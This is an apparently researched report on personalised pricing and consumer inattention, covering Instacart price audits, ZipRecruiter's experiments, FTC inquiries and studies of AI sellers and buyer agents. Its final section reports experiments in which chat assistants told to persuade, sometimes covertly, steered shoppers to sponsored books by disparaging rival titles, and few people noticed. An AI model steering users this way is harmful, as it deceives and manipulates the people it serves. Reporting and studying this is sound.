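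All participants knew that an algorithm set the prices and might change them. Before the first round, some also had to open a notice in bold saying that their decision to buy or not might affect the price in later rounds. Those who saw it typically spent about 24 seconds on that screen, and 96% then correctly answered a question about it, although 23% had gone back to reread it first.

The notice alone did not change behaviour in the first round. In the second, after participants had seen their own price move, those with the notice were 20.5 percentage points less likely to buy than people without it who were playing their last round. The gap was 11.1 points in the third round and disappeared in the fourth, when there was no later price to influence.

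Those gaps overstate the difference the notice made, because the comparison group had no future rounds to think about. Some participants without the notice worked out the rule from experience and also held back in the second round when they expected another. Porat reports that this effect was much greater with the notice, so the notice did make a difference, but of less than 20.5 points.

Participants who held back also gave up worthwhile purchases. Among those with the notice whose second-round price was no higher than the value they put on the card, 55% refused to buy, compared with 24% of the last-round players without the notice. Some of those who refused got a lower price later.

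The two experiments tested different parts of the process:

| | OECD experiment | Porat's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the notice appeared | On the shop's pages, repeatedly | On a separate screen before the first round |
| Who noticed it | 6–38% recalled it in Dublin, 4–15% in Santiago | Everyone had to open it |
| Who understood it | Most people remained unaware of personalised pricing | 96% answered a question correctly |
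| What they did | No detectable change in purchases | Fewer purchases while a later price was at stake |

Porat says the experiment does not show whether consumers read notices. The experiment also used price steps of $1 on a $7 product, which are hard to miss. If the algorithm had moved the price by five cents, participants would have had less reason to refuse to buy and probably less chance of learning that refusing worked.

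The content of the notices may matter as much as their position. Porat told people that their own choices could change the next price, which suggests they can influence it. The weaker OECD notice disclosed only that the retailer had used their data. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025, which Nguyen (2025), in *How to Test New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Law*, quotes as "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Neither experiment tested that sentence, though the weaker OECD notice is the closest to it. A shopper who reads New York's notice still doesn't know whether she is paying more or less than others.

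The computer industry's trade association, CCIA, objects to the New York notice for nearly the opposite reason. In *Why New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Misses the Mark* (2025), it argues that the disclaimer is likely to mislead consumers, and points out that it covers the use of any customer information, from a postcode to a browsing history. A shopper might well take the notice on a loyalty discount as a warning of a surcharge. The OECD results suggest that few shoppers would see the notice at all, although capital letters beside every affected price could be harder to miss.

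Sellers may also have some freedom in how they word a notice. *Consumers Beware* (van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of disclosing personalised prices and found that the wording affected people's intention to buy. A seller could use such tests to find the wording that puts off the fewest customers. But the study measured stated intentions, and the OECD experiment shows how far these can differ from behaviour.

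### Resentment depends on finding out

If customers punish only what they discover, a seller can reduce the risk by treating them fairly or by making unfair treatment harder to see. JCK reports that Eric Anderson suggested a form of the second option to retailers, which was to make discounts "private" by emailing them only to people who hadn't just bought the product at full price. This spares recent buyers an unpleasant surprise, but it also means that the people who paid the most aren't told about the lower price.

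*Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* found that sellers in the laboratory also avoided charging customers different prices when everyone could see the prices. The experiment doesn't involve ripples, but it supports the idea that being seen restrains sellers more than their own sense of fairness does.

The Canadian survey gives a further reason to expect small hidden changes. If people resent an unjustified rise of 5% as much as one of 15%, a seller gains little goodwill by keeping a visible rise small. The main benefit of a smaller rise is that fewer people will discover it. This is a prediction from incentives, as the researchers did not observe any seller switching from a visible practice to a hidden one.

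But exposure can be very expensive. The store in the earlier example gained $50 a week from a five-cent rise, or $2,600 a year. Suppose that, after exposure, it lost 14.8% of its orders for 28 months, as the catalogue retailer did. If its normal profit were $1,000 a week, it would lose about $18,000 in profit. The rise would then be worth making only if the chance of exposure during the year were below about one in seven.

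That calculation probably exaggerates the deterrent, since the catalogue customers were reacting to discounts of more than 60% rather than a five-cent rise. It also assumes that most customers hear about the rise. The deterrent is stronger for a national brand whose pricing makes the news, as Instacart's tests did, than for a corner shop.

Fear of exposure can restrain a seller even when customers are unlikely to compare prices. ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers find staff, capped its experimental personalised prices at $499 a month, partly because it worried that higher prices would damage goodwill. Dubé and Misra, who designed the experiment, thought most customers would never learn about the price differences, because employers had to register before they could see a price (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2022). But a quote of $600 can put an employer off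 even if it doesn't know what others pay. The cap prevented the most conspicuous prices but allowed smaller differences below $499.

### Who gained and lost at ZipRecruiter

Personalised pricing also helps some buyers, who would lose that benefit if a rule made sellers abandon the practice. In *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, when prices were public, sellers were more likely to overcharge customers with a low willingness to pay. A store that is afraid to give a poorer customer a discount publicly may charge her more than she can afford.

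Dubé and Misra measured gains and losses with real customers. In 2015 ZipRecruiter normally charged new subscribers $99 a month. In a first experiment, it showed prospective customers randomly chosen prices, and Dubé and Misra used the results to predict how employers with different characteristics would respond to each price. They calculated that the most profitable single price was $327, and that personalised prices based on what employers entered at registration would raise expected profit by a further 19%.

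At those prices, 63% of employers would pay less than $327. These employers tended to be smaller, typically with 10 staff compared with 20 for those who would pay more. But employers as a group would be worse off. Their average consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays, would fall by 25%, from about $95 to $71.

A second experiment with new customers tested the predictions for small employers:

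| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Average revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personalised pricing earned more than the $249 price without signing up more customers. The difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

Who gained depends heavily on the price we assume ZipRecruiter would otherwise have charged. Most employers gained compared with paying $327, but none gained compared with the $99 they would have paid before the experiments, because no personalised price in the test was below $99. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 shortly after the first experiment. Dubé and Misra estimate that personalised prices capped at $499 reduced total consumer surplus by 11% compared with $249, but by only 2% compared with $327.

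They also show that the verdict depends on how much weight one gives to buyers who gain little. Their general measure is

S = ((1/N) Σ Vᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where Vᵢ is the surplus of buyer i and N is the number of buyers. With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, while r = −1 gives more weight to buyers with a small surplus. Suppose two buyers have surpluses of $10 and $90 under a single price, and $20 and $60 under personalised prices. The ordinary average falls from $50 to $40, but the measure with r = −1 rises from $18 to $30. In ZipRecruiter's case, compared with the $327 price, the ordinary average fell by 25% and the measure with r = −1 rose by 39%.

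People who cite these results in policy arguments tend to take one side. CCIA cites the study in arguing that personalised pricing resembles a store giving discounts to price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. The Sling, a competition-policy site, replies that a customer charged the most she is willing to pay, such as $2.65 for a dozen eggs she values at $2.65, gains nothing by buying. That is correct if the seller knows each customer's limit exactly, but ZipRecruiter's estimates were far too rough for that, so many employers who paid less than $327 still gained from the purchase.

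Limiting the data a seller may use does not reliably help buyers either. Dubé and Misra simulated prices based on different combinations of six kinds of information, such as location, job category and the benefits a job offered. Every combination left employers as a group with less surplus than the $327 price did, but some combinations with less information left them worse off than others with more.

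The employers were businesses choosing a monthly subscription, and the software estimated their willingness to pay, not how closely they watched the price. A seller that personalised prices by attention would charge inattentive buyers the most. The ZipRecruiter results give no reason to think those buyers would be richer, so the argument that personalised prices help poorer buyers doesn't apply to prices based on inattention.

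## What audits of deployed pricing software found

Audits have found pricing software showing people different prices for the same groceries at the same time. They haven't found it raising one shopper's prices by a few cents at a time, but they could hardly have detected this because they compared many buyers once instead of following one buyer for months. The best evidence on prices over time comes from a grocery chain whose pricing barely changed after it installed electronic shelf labels.

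### Identical carts on Instacart

In September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at agreed times and filled their carts with the same products from the same store. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, ran the tests with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news outlet More Perfect Union. The three groups published the results that December.

Researchers ran five tests, at a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. In four tests, volunteers joined a video call, where researchers helped them find 18 to 20 products. In the fifth, they sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store. The results there looked the same, so the volunteers' locations probably don't explain the price differences. To keep delivery costs out of the comparison, volunteers chose store pickup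 or entered the store's address. They took screenshots and stopped before paying. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent screenshots that were complete and accurate enough to use.

About 74% of the products appeared at more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Some examples:

| Store | Product | Prices shown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
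| Safeway, Washington | A dozen eggs | $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69, $4.79 | 20% |
| Safeway, Seattle | Wheat Thins crackers | $3.99, $4.31, $4.69, $4.89 | 23% |
| Safeway, Seattle | Ten Clif energy bars | $19.43, $19.99, $21.99 | 13% |
| Target, North Canton | Farfalle pasta | $1.19, $1.39, $1.43 | 20% |

The price differences partly cancelled out across a basket, so totals varied by only about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. At the Saint Paul store, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. In November, a smaller check of two products at 15 retailers found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

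The investigators' best-known figure is that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. They took Instacart's estimate that such a family spends $17,424 a year on groceries and multiplied it by 7%, the gap between the lowest and highest totals, which gives $1,220. The estimate therefore compares a family that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest.

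Most shoppers' totals were much closer together than that. In North Canton, 63% saw one of the two lowest totals, $84.43 and $84.81, while 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average shopper there would have paid about 2% more than the lowest total, or roughly $350 extra a year on the same annual spending.

Even $350 may be too high, because the lowest price may not have been the normal one. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, $4.89. If that was the usual price, the test gave the other 38% a discount and overcharged nobody. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, reports that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but this figure has the same problem and comes from the Seattle store alone. Estimating what shoppers lost would require knowing what each store would have charged without the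 tests.

### Eversight and smart rounding

The software behind the tests came from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022. In its announcement, Instacart said retailers could use the software to run "ongoing individualized micro price point experiments at-scale". The company has claimed the software can increase a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

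Eversight tests prices for many products together. According to Instacart's website, small changes across many stores create an "orthogonal array" of data, a standard way of testing many things at once. If coffee and cheese each had two prices, for example, four groups of shoppers would each see a different combination. Half of the shoppers who saw the higher coffee price would also see the higher cheese price, and the other half would see the lower one, so the software could measure the effect of each price separately. This kind of design would explain why one shopper with the lowest total in the audit saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

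Accounts of a related tool, "smart rounding", differ. Yahoo Finance's *Instacart Was Charging Wildly Diverging Prices for Different Shoppers, an Investigation Found* (2025) quotes a shareholder letter in which Instacart said the tool used machine learning to help retailers "improve price perception and drive incremental sales". TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports that the tool adjusts prices in fractional increments to test how sensitive shoppers are to price, and that Instacart inadvertently confirmed the practice in an email exchange with Costco. But Gardner and Gedye associate smart rounding with differences of 10% or more.

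"Price perception" suggests the tool may choose endings that make a price look low. Levy and colleagues' survey found that shoppers were less likely to notice a price rise if the new price ended in 9, so software that favoured such endings could make rises harder to notice, even if it was designed only to increase sales. Eleven of the 15 prices in the table end in 9, but stores used that ending long before they had machine learning.

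### Random prices or personal ones

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. It described the tests as limited and short-term, and said only ten retail partners ran them. It also denied that the tests were dynamic pricing, telling CBS (2025) that "Prices never change in real time."

The audit results are consistent with random assignment of prices. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners compared the prices shown to shoppers by age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart, and found only small differences, none statistically meaningful. But with fewer than 40 usable carts per test on average, they could easily have missed a modest link between price and these traits, and they had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

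Gardner and Gedye point out that Instacart's and Eversight's patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart said the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The patents are weak evidence of what the companies did in September 2025, because they show only what the companies had thought of doing.

The dispute dates back to at least September 2000. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a BBC report from that month that Amazon's existing customers paid more, and a statement about "random price testing" that Amazon issued 19 days later.

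Instacart's claim that retailers control their own prices is less convincing in Target's case. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the investigators published their findings, Instacart ended all item price tests. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. But it still lets retailers and food brands test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Both families could see coffee at $7.99 and only one get a dollar off, without Instacart breaking its promise.

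### How the tests differ from price ripples

The Instacart tests found price differences between buyers at the same moment, whereas a ripple is a change in price over time. A shopper could remember last week's prices perfectly and still not know that someone else was seeing a lower price.

Many of the differences were also far too large to be ripples. A 13% gap on a $4.00 product is 52 cents. *Priced Out, Pushed Out* (Glottmann and Cosby, 2026), a paper from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, reports gaps of 7 cents to $2.56 between the lowest and highest prices. A few neighbouring prices were closer together, such as $1.39 and $1.43 for the pasta. The volunteers bought nothing, as instructed, so the audit provides no evidence about which prices shoppers overlook or how they react.

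The investigation found that Instacart had told retailers that shoppers wouldn't notice the price changes, a kind of evidence missing from the supermarket records. The company wrote on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that prices changed by a negligible amount on only a few of each shopper's products.

A price test works equally well whether or not shoppers read every price carefully. If they ignore the difference between $4.69 and $4.79, sales will be the same at both prices, and the retailer will learn that it can charge the extra ten cents. The retailer would have detected their inattention, or perhaps their indifference, without looking for it.

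The audit's closest finding to ripples was variation in the crossed-out "original" prices, which nobody paid. All the shoppers at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the app showed them an original price of $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. Saltine crackers in Seattle cost everyone $3.99, marked down from $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. Shoppers who don't remember last week's price may rely on the app's "original" price, which can differ from shopper to shopper.

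### What the software suppliers told the FTC

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight suppliers of pricing software to provide information about their products. In January 2025 its staff summarised documents from six of them: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey (FTC, 2025). Together these companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware stores.

Some of the suppliers' tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others choose offers for individuals. The tools can update their recommendations as rarely as once a month or as often as every minute. Several suppliers said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed increases of 1% to 4% in profit margins. These figures came from the suppliers' own documents and marketing, and the staff did not test them.

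Two of the staff's examples are particularly relevant to inattention. A pharmacy could leave its regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy the product anyway. Those customers would pay more than other people without their own price ever rising, so even someone who remembered every past price would notice nothing. A retailer could also infer that someone who orders infant formula with fast delivery is a rushed parent who cares less about price. Pricing on that inference would be close to setting prices by how much attention a person can spare.

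Both examples are hypothetical, since the staff described what the tools could do but did not establish that any client had done it. Some suppliers objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the FTC's outgoing majority of rushing out the summaries after a couple of months of document collection. Ferguson later became chairman, and by August 2026 the FTC had still not released a full report, according to TechSpot's *FTC warns companies over AI-powered personalized pricing*.

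In October 2026 the FTC began a new study, this time of the companies that charge the prices. It ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to document the data and tools they use (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each had 45 days to respond. The study has so far produced no findings on air fares.

### The same ride at different fares

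In an audit of ride-hailing in March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked fares on Uber and Lyft, usually within six minutes of each other. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reports that on 30 routes the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of fares was 42.4%. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people got 29 different prices.

Much of the spread came from discounts. In Phoenix, 18 people recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, their fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of roughly 9%. Thirteen got discounts, and final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it for promotions. A rider who gets a discount because of her past behaviour pays a personalised price, even if the base fare is the same for everyone.

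The differences in base fares are harder to interpret. Thirty-seven people checked one Lyft route in Atlanta within the same minute, and before discounts they saw either about $12.93 or exactly $14.99. Lyft may have sorted them into two groups, or the fare may have changed during that minute. Consumer Reports could not control for the supply of drivers, the precision of each phone's location or delays in loading the app, all of which the companies say can affect fares. Lyft also argued that dozens of people checking the same route would themselves have increased demand. Experts Consumer Reports consulted thought the groups were too small to do so in busy cities.

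The evidence on false discounts depends less on timing. One rider saw a fare of $65.95 with $82.08 crossed out, while 40 others on the same route saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Consumer Reports judged that 12.4% of the advertised discounts were fake in this way. Uber and Lyft deny inventing higher prices. Uber said a crossed-out fare beside "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares, not a claim that it has cut the price.

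### Electronic labels and a null result

Electronic shelf labels let a store change prices remotely instead of replacing paper tags. Walmart said in 2026 that it would install them in all of its more than 4,600 US stores by the end of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Walmart, Best Buy and other stores now use digital price tags* (2026). Critics, including Glottmann and Cosby, worry that the labels will bring online pricing tactics into physical stores.

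Economists Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Evan Sanders and Robert Bray looked for surge pricing (temporary price rises when demand is high) at a grocery chain that began using electronic shelf labels in October 2022. Their data covered 2019 to 2024 and contained more than 180 million observations, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels*. Before the change, temporary price increases affected 0.005% of products on a given day, Newsday reports. That is one product in a store that stocks 20,000, and the labels had no effect on the figure.

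The total number of price changes matters more for ripples. Coupons in the News' *Nothing to fear here* (2025), which identifies the chain as Schnucks, reports that about 4.5% of a store's prices changed on a typical day, and that this share barely changed after the labels were installed. If the cost of replacing labels had been keeping Schnucks from making many small price changes, the number of changes should have jumped.

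This is reassuring about one chain in its first two years with the labels. However, the main test was for temporary price rises, so a store would still have passed if it had made the same number of changes but more of them had been small and permanent. The labels also show everyone in the aisle the same price.

Schnucks may not have had software that would have changed prices more often. Gardner and Gedye report that Instacart sells electronic labels called Carrot Tags, and that one patent describes testing prices on such labels across a network of stores. Instacart told the investigators that the labels were "not currently integrated" with its price-testing software. Walmart says it will not use its labels for individual or dynamic pricing.

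### Posted and personalised prices compared

Personalised prices in an app make inattention easier to exploit in most respects, but they also give sellers less reason to keep price changes small.

| | Posted price on a shelf | Personalised price in an app | Exploiting inattention is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | Staff time, or very little with electronic labels | Almost nothing | Slightly easier |
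| What the seller knows | Mainly what each store sells | What each person buys and clicks on | Easier |
| Comparing notes | Shoppers can compare receipts | Shoppers must check at the same moment | Easier |
| A past price to remember | Usually | For groceries, but rarely for rides | Harder with ripples, easier with false discounts |
| Speed of learning | One price per store at a time | Many prices at once | Easier for groups, not for individuals |
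| Who can see the whole pattern | Anyone who collects the prices | Only the seller | Easier |

The cost of changing a price probably matters less than it seems to. Sayag and colleagues' model predicts more frequent and smaller price changes as that cost falls, but this didn't happen at Schnucks. A grocer that plans its prices around a weekly advertisement may see little reason to change them between advertisements, even if doing so is cheap. Unlike a shelf label, however, an app can change a price for just one person.

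Sellers can know a great deal about each customer. One Kroger shopper who requested her data under a state privacy law received 62 pages, and Consumer Reports found that Kroger's profiles included guesses about income, education and family size. Few of those details show whether someone reads prices. Online behaviour is more informative. According to FTC staff, software can record scrolling, mouse movements and the sorting of products from cheapest to most expensive. A seller could leave prices alone for shoppers who sort this way, since they are paying attention to price, and raise them for others, but no audit has shown a seller doing this.

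Comparing personalised prices takes far more than two receipts, which makes it much easier for a seller to avoid discovery. The Instacart investigators had to recruit hundreds of people and coordinate them by video call, and Uber still disputes that two requests made a minute apart are for the same trip. But one well-organised comparison was enough to end Instacart's tests across the whole platform.

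Sellers benefit from keeping price rises small only when buyers remember an earlier price, as online grocery shoppers usually do. These shoppers may also have a written record, like the Yahoo Finance writer who checked their own Costco orders after the news about Instacart. Ride-hailing passengers mostly have no earlier price in mind. Economist Mark Tremblay told Consumer Reports that people have some idea what eggs or milk should cost but rarely take the same ride repeatedly. A ride-hailing company can therefore add five dollars to a fare instead of five cents at a time, or show a higher fare crossed out and let passengers think they have saved money.

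Software learns quickly about large price differences and slowly about ripples. Suppose that one in ten people who see coffee at $4.00 buy it, and that each extra cent drives away 1% of those buyers. The number of people who must see each price for the seller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

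where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy at the two prices. A 50-cent rise would cut the share from 10% to 5%, and about 430 people at each price would be enough. A five-cent rise would cut it only to 9.5%, and the test would need about 55,000 people at each price. This is one reason for a seller to test gaps of 10% or more, as some of the Instacart tests did. But Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, so it could have tested ripples on popular products too.

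Running the 50-cent test on a single shopper who looked at the coffee once a week would take more than 16 years. The software therefore has to group her with people who seem similar and assume that she behaves as they do. A store with posted prices learns even more slowly because it must compare different weeks or branches, where the weather and the customers also differ. In McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos gives the difficulty of measuring customers' responses as a reason not to expect surge pricing in grocery stores.

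Anyone can record posted prices, as the people who copied down British shelf prices every week did. But when prices are personalised, an outsider sees only the prices shown to the people she recruits. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which has been investigating personalised pricing since March, told the FTC that consumers often can't determine whether a company used their data to set a price. This lack of visibility protects sellers who exploit inattention. An investigator with the legal power to demand a seller's records might learn things that are missing from Dominick's price files, such as who saw which price, what they did next and what the software was designed to maximise.

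## How AI agents sell and buy in controlled tests

Language models have bargained poorly when researchers told them to maximise profit, but they have steered shoppers very effectively when told to promote particular products. Buyer agents can read every price, yet many accept unwanted charges or favour a more expensive product because of one flattering sentence. No study seems to have tested whether a profit-seeking agent learns by itself to make many small price rises or many small concessions.

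### Sellers that settle in the first round

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) had language models sell optional extras for a car, such as leather seats and larger wheels, to simulated buyers. In each of 7,500 negotiations, the seller was given the bundle of extras, what it cost to supply, and a rough description of the buyer, including age and income bands, but not the highest price the buyer would pay. The seller was instructed to earn a profit and had up to five rounds to make an offer, accept a counter-offer or walk away.

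Lei compared three models with two simple programs. One made random offers, and the other followed a concession rule, opening at about 2.2 times the list price of the extras and coming down in equal steps towards 1.1 times.

| Seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average profit per negotiation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 73% | $14,774 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 | 1.03 |
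| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Over 99% | $5,980 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The models nearly always closed the deal with their first offer, and Kimi did so all 7,500 times. A more detailed prompt made DeepSeek settle for even less, an average of $4,143. The three models ran with reasoning off. A larger DeepSeek model with reasoning on still earned only $5,232 over 100 negotiations.

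This is weaker evidence about bargaining than it looks. If the simulator picks each option in Lei's catalogue equally often, the average bundle has a list price of about $13,700 and costs the seller half that. DeepSeek's average deal is then almost exactly the list price, and the concession rule's is about $27,000. The simulated buyers would often pay double the list price, which a real car buyer could look up on the manufacturer's website. The rule also averaged fewer than two rounds per negotiation, so it made few concessions and got most of its profit from a high opening price.

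Lei's buyers also could not be inattentive. They accepted any price up to what the extras were worth to them at that moment, however the seller had arrived at it. Each additional round reduced what they would pay, which put a seller who conceded in many small steps at a disadvantage. Unlike the people who bargained over a flat or a laptop, these buyers did not infer from shrinking concessions that the seller was near its limit.

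In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. For about 80 rounds, each model ran a simulated store that offered a product and a price to each of 24 simulated customers, competing against three rivals that followed fixed rules. The highest earner, Claude Opus 4.6, made $2,976, or 32% of what it could have made if it had known every customer's preferences and the best price to charge. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning off and $1,936 with reasoning at high effort. Even then, about three-quarters of the profit it missed came from sales it won at too low a price. Newer models have replaced both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

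Ahmed and colleagues programmed the rivals in this experiment to follow a rule much like the one discussed earlier, in which software raises a customer's price for as long as she keeps buying. After each sale, the rivals raised that customer's price by $0.50 to $1.50, on a product that cost them about $75, and after each lost sale they lowered it by half as much. Opus 4.6 instead kept a list of the product and price that had worked for each customer, headed "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE." It had little reason to try raising prices, because the customers always compared full prices and would have noticed a rise of one cent.

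### What a buyer agent's questions give away

Alavi and Nozari used two kinds of instruction in their headphone experiment to test how much a buyer agent reveals about willingness to pay. Some agents received a description of a consumer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, written to suggest a particular maximum price between $50 and $500. Others received the maximum itself and were told to keep it secret. The experiment included 60 conversations for each of six maximum prices under each kind of instruction, or 720 in all. No people took part. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best, played the buyer, the seller and the observer who estimated the maximum.

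The observer's estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended maximum when the agent had only a description, but by only 21 cents when the agent had a secret figure. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with secret figures. Even with descriptions, only 58% of estimates came within 25% of the intended maximum. The average estimate for the student with an intended maximum of $50 was $88.

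Alavi and Nozari then had another copy of the model delete every reference to the consumer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from the conversations. The estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the way the agent shopped revealed enough. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 gap between two pairs of headphones, while the audiophile's agent asked about frequency response and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

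A seller could tell from this hesitation which agents watch prices, just as it can identify price-conscious human shoppers when they sort by price. But the seller in this experiment had a fixed price list and could only offer discounts of up to 10% to buyers who asked, so the results don't measure what a consumer would lose.

The researchers also set the "true" maximum. No consumer had paid or named it, so the close match shows that a language model's estimates of what a student or an audiophile would spend are similar to the researchers' own. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the agent can't stop the leak, because it comes from shopping faithfully for the person described. They base this on the finding that editing after the conversation didn't remove the leak. They didn't test an agent told beforehand to ask every seller the same questions, whatever the consumer was like. The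 agents with secret budgets behaved a little like that, and they revealed much less.

### An assistant with products to promote

The best evidence on real shoppers comes from Salvi and colleagues, who asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from about $3 to $10. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the products as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. Each chat assistant ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). All five models had similar effects, though newer versions have since replaced most of them.

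| How the store promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat listing them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

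Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A chat window alone made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but an instruction to persuade nearly tripled the rate. Labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The low scores in the first two rows aren't surprising, since there was hardly any steering to notice. The third row is more worrying because only 22% of those participants said they had noticed any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books the assistant favoured.

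The models praised the sponsored books almost every time, but success was more closely associated with adding caveats about the rival books and with describing those books briefly and flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own methods of persuasion. Still, it suggests a way to exploit inattention that doesn't involve prices. A shopper who gets a dull two-line description of a good book can't easily tell what the assistant left out.

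The participants lost no money by following the advice, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, regardless of price. They also can't have cared much which book they had chosen, since about two-thirds took a dollar instead when the researchers offered it. People may resist more when they are spending their own money on something expensive, such as a laptop. The steering left some resentment. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with about 1 point in the search group.

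### Whether software weighs a small price difference

A buyer agent that reads every price may still give price too little weight. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much more a model would pay for a product because of a sentence in its description.

They showed a model two products with the same price, similar specifications and equal ratings, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26% until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices the product wins when it costs a fraction g more than its rival, then

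price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

Suppose buyers choose the product 60% of the time when it costs 12% more and 30% of the time when it costs 18% more. A straight line between those points suggests they would choose it half the time at 14% more, so the sentence is worth $14 on a $100 pair of headphones.

The main study ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The buyers were all software. These are some of the results for headphones:

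| Sentence added to the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival's says "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

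A preference for the best-seller isn't necessarily a mistake, because other people's purchases may be evidence of quality. The preference in the fourth row is harder to defend, because both sentences state the same fact, but GPT-4o would accept a price 22.3% higher with the first wording.

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that sentence was a best-seller claim or neutral. Raising prices showed that one sentence was worth about six times as much as the other, a difference that an ordinary comparison at equal prices would have missed.

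The results without an added sentence are more relevant to price ripples. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B chose the more expensive one at most 1% of the time. Claude Haiku chose it 18% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35%, and Amazon's small model Nova Micro 44%. Being listed first was also worth up to 3.2% of the price with the models most sensitive to price, and 14% with GPT-4o mini.

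On a $4.00 bag of coffee, 3.2% is about 13 cents. A shopping app that lists the store's own brand first might therefore charge a few cents more for it without losing even a fairly careful agent. The effect resembles a range of inattention, but human shoppers forget last week's price or don't bother to check it, whereas the model is given both products' prices and favors the first one listed. Buecheler and colleagues didn't give any model an earlier price to recall, but an agent that keeps its user's receipts should be able to do so easily.

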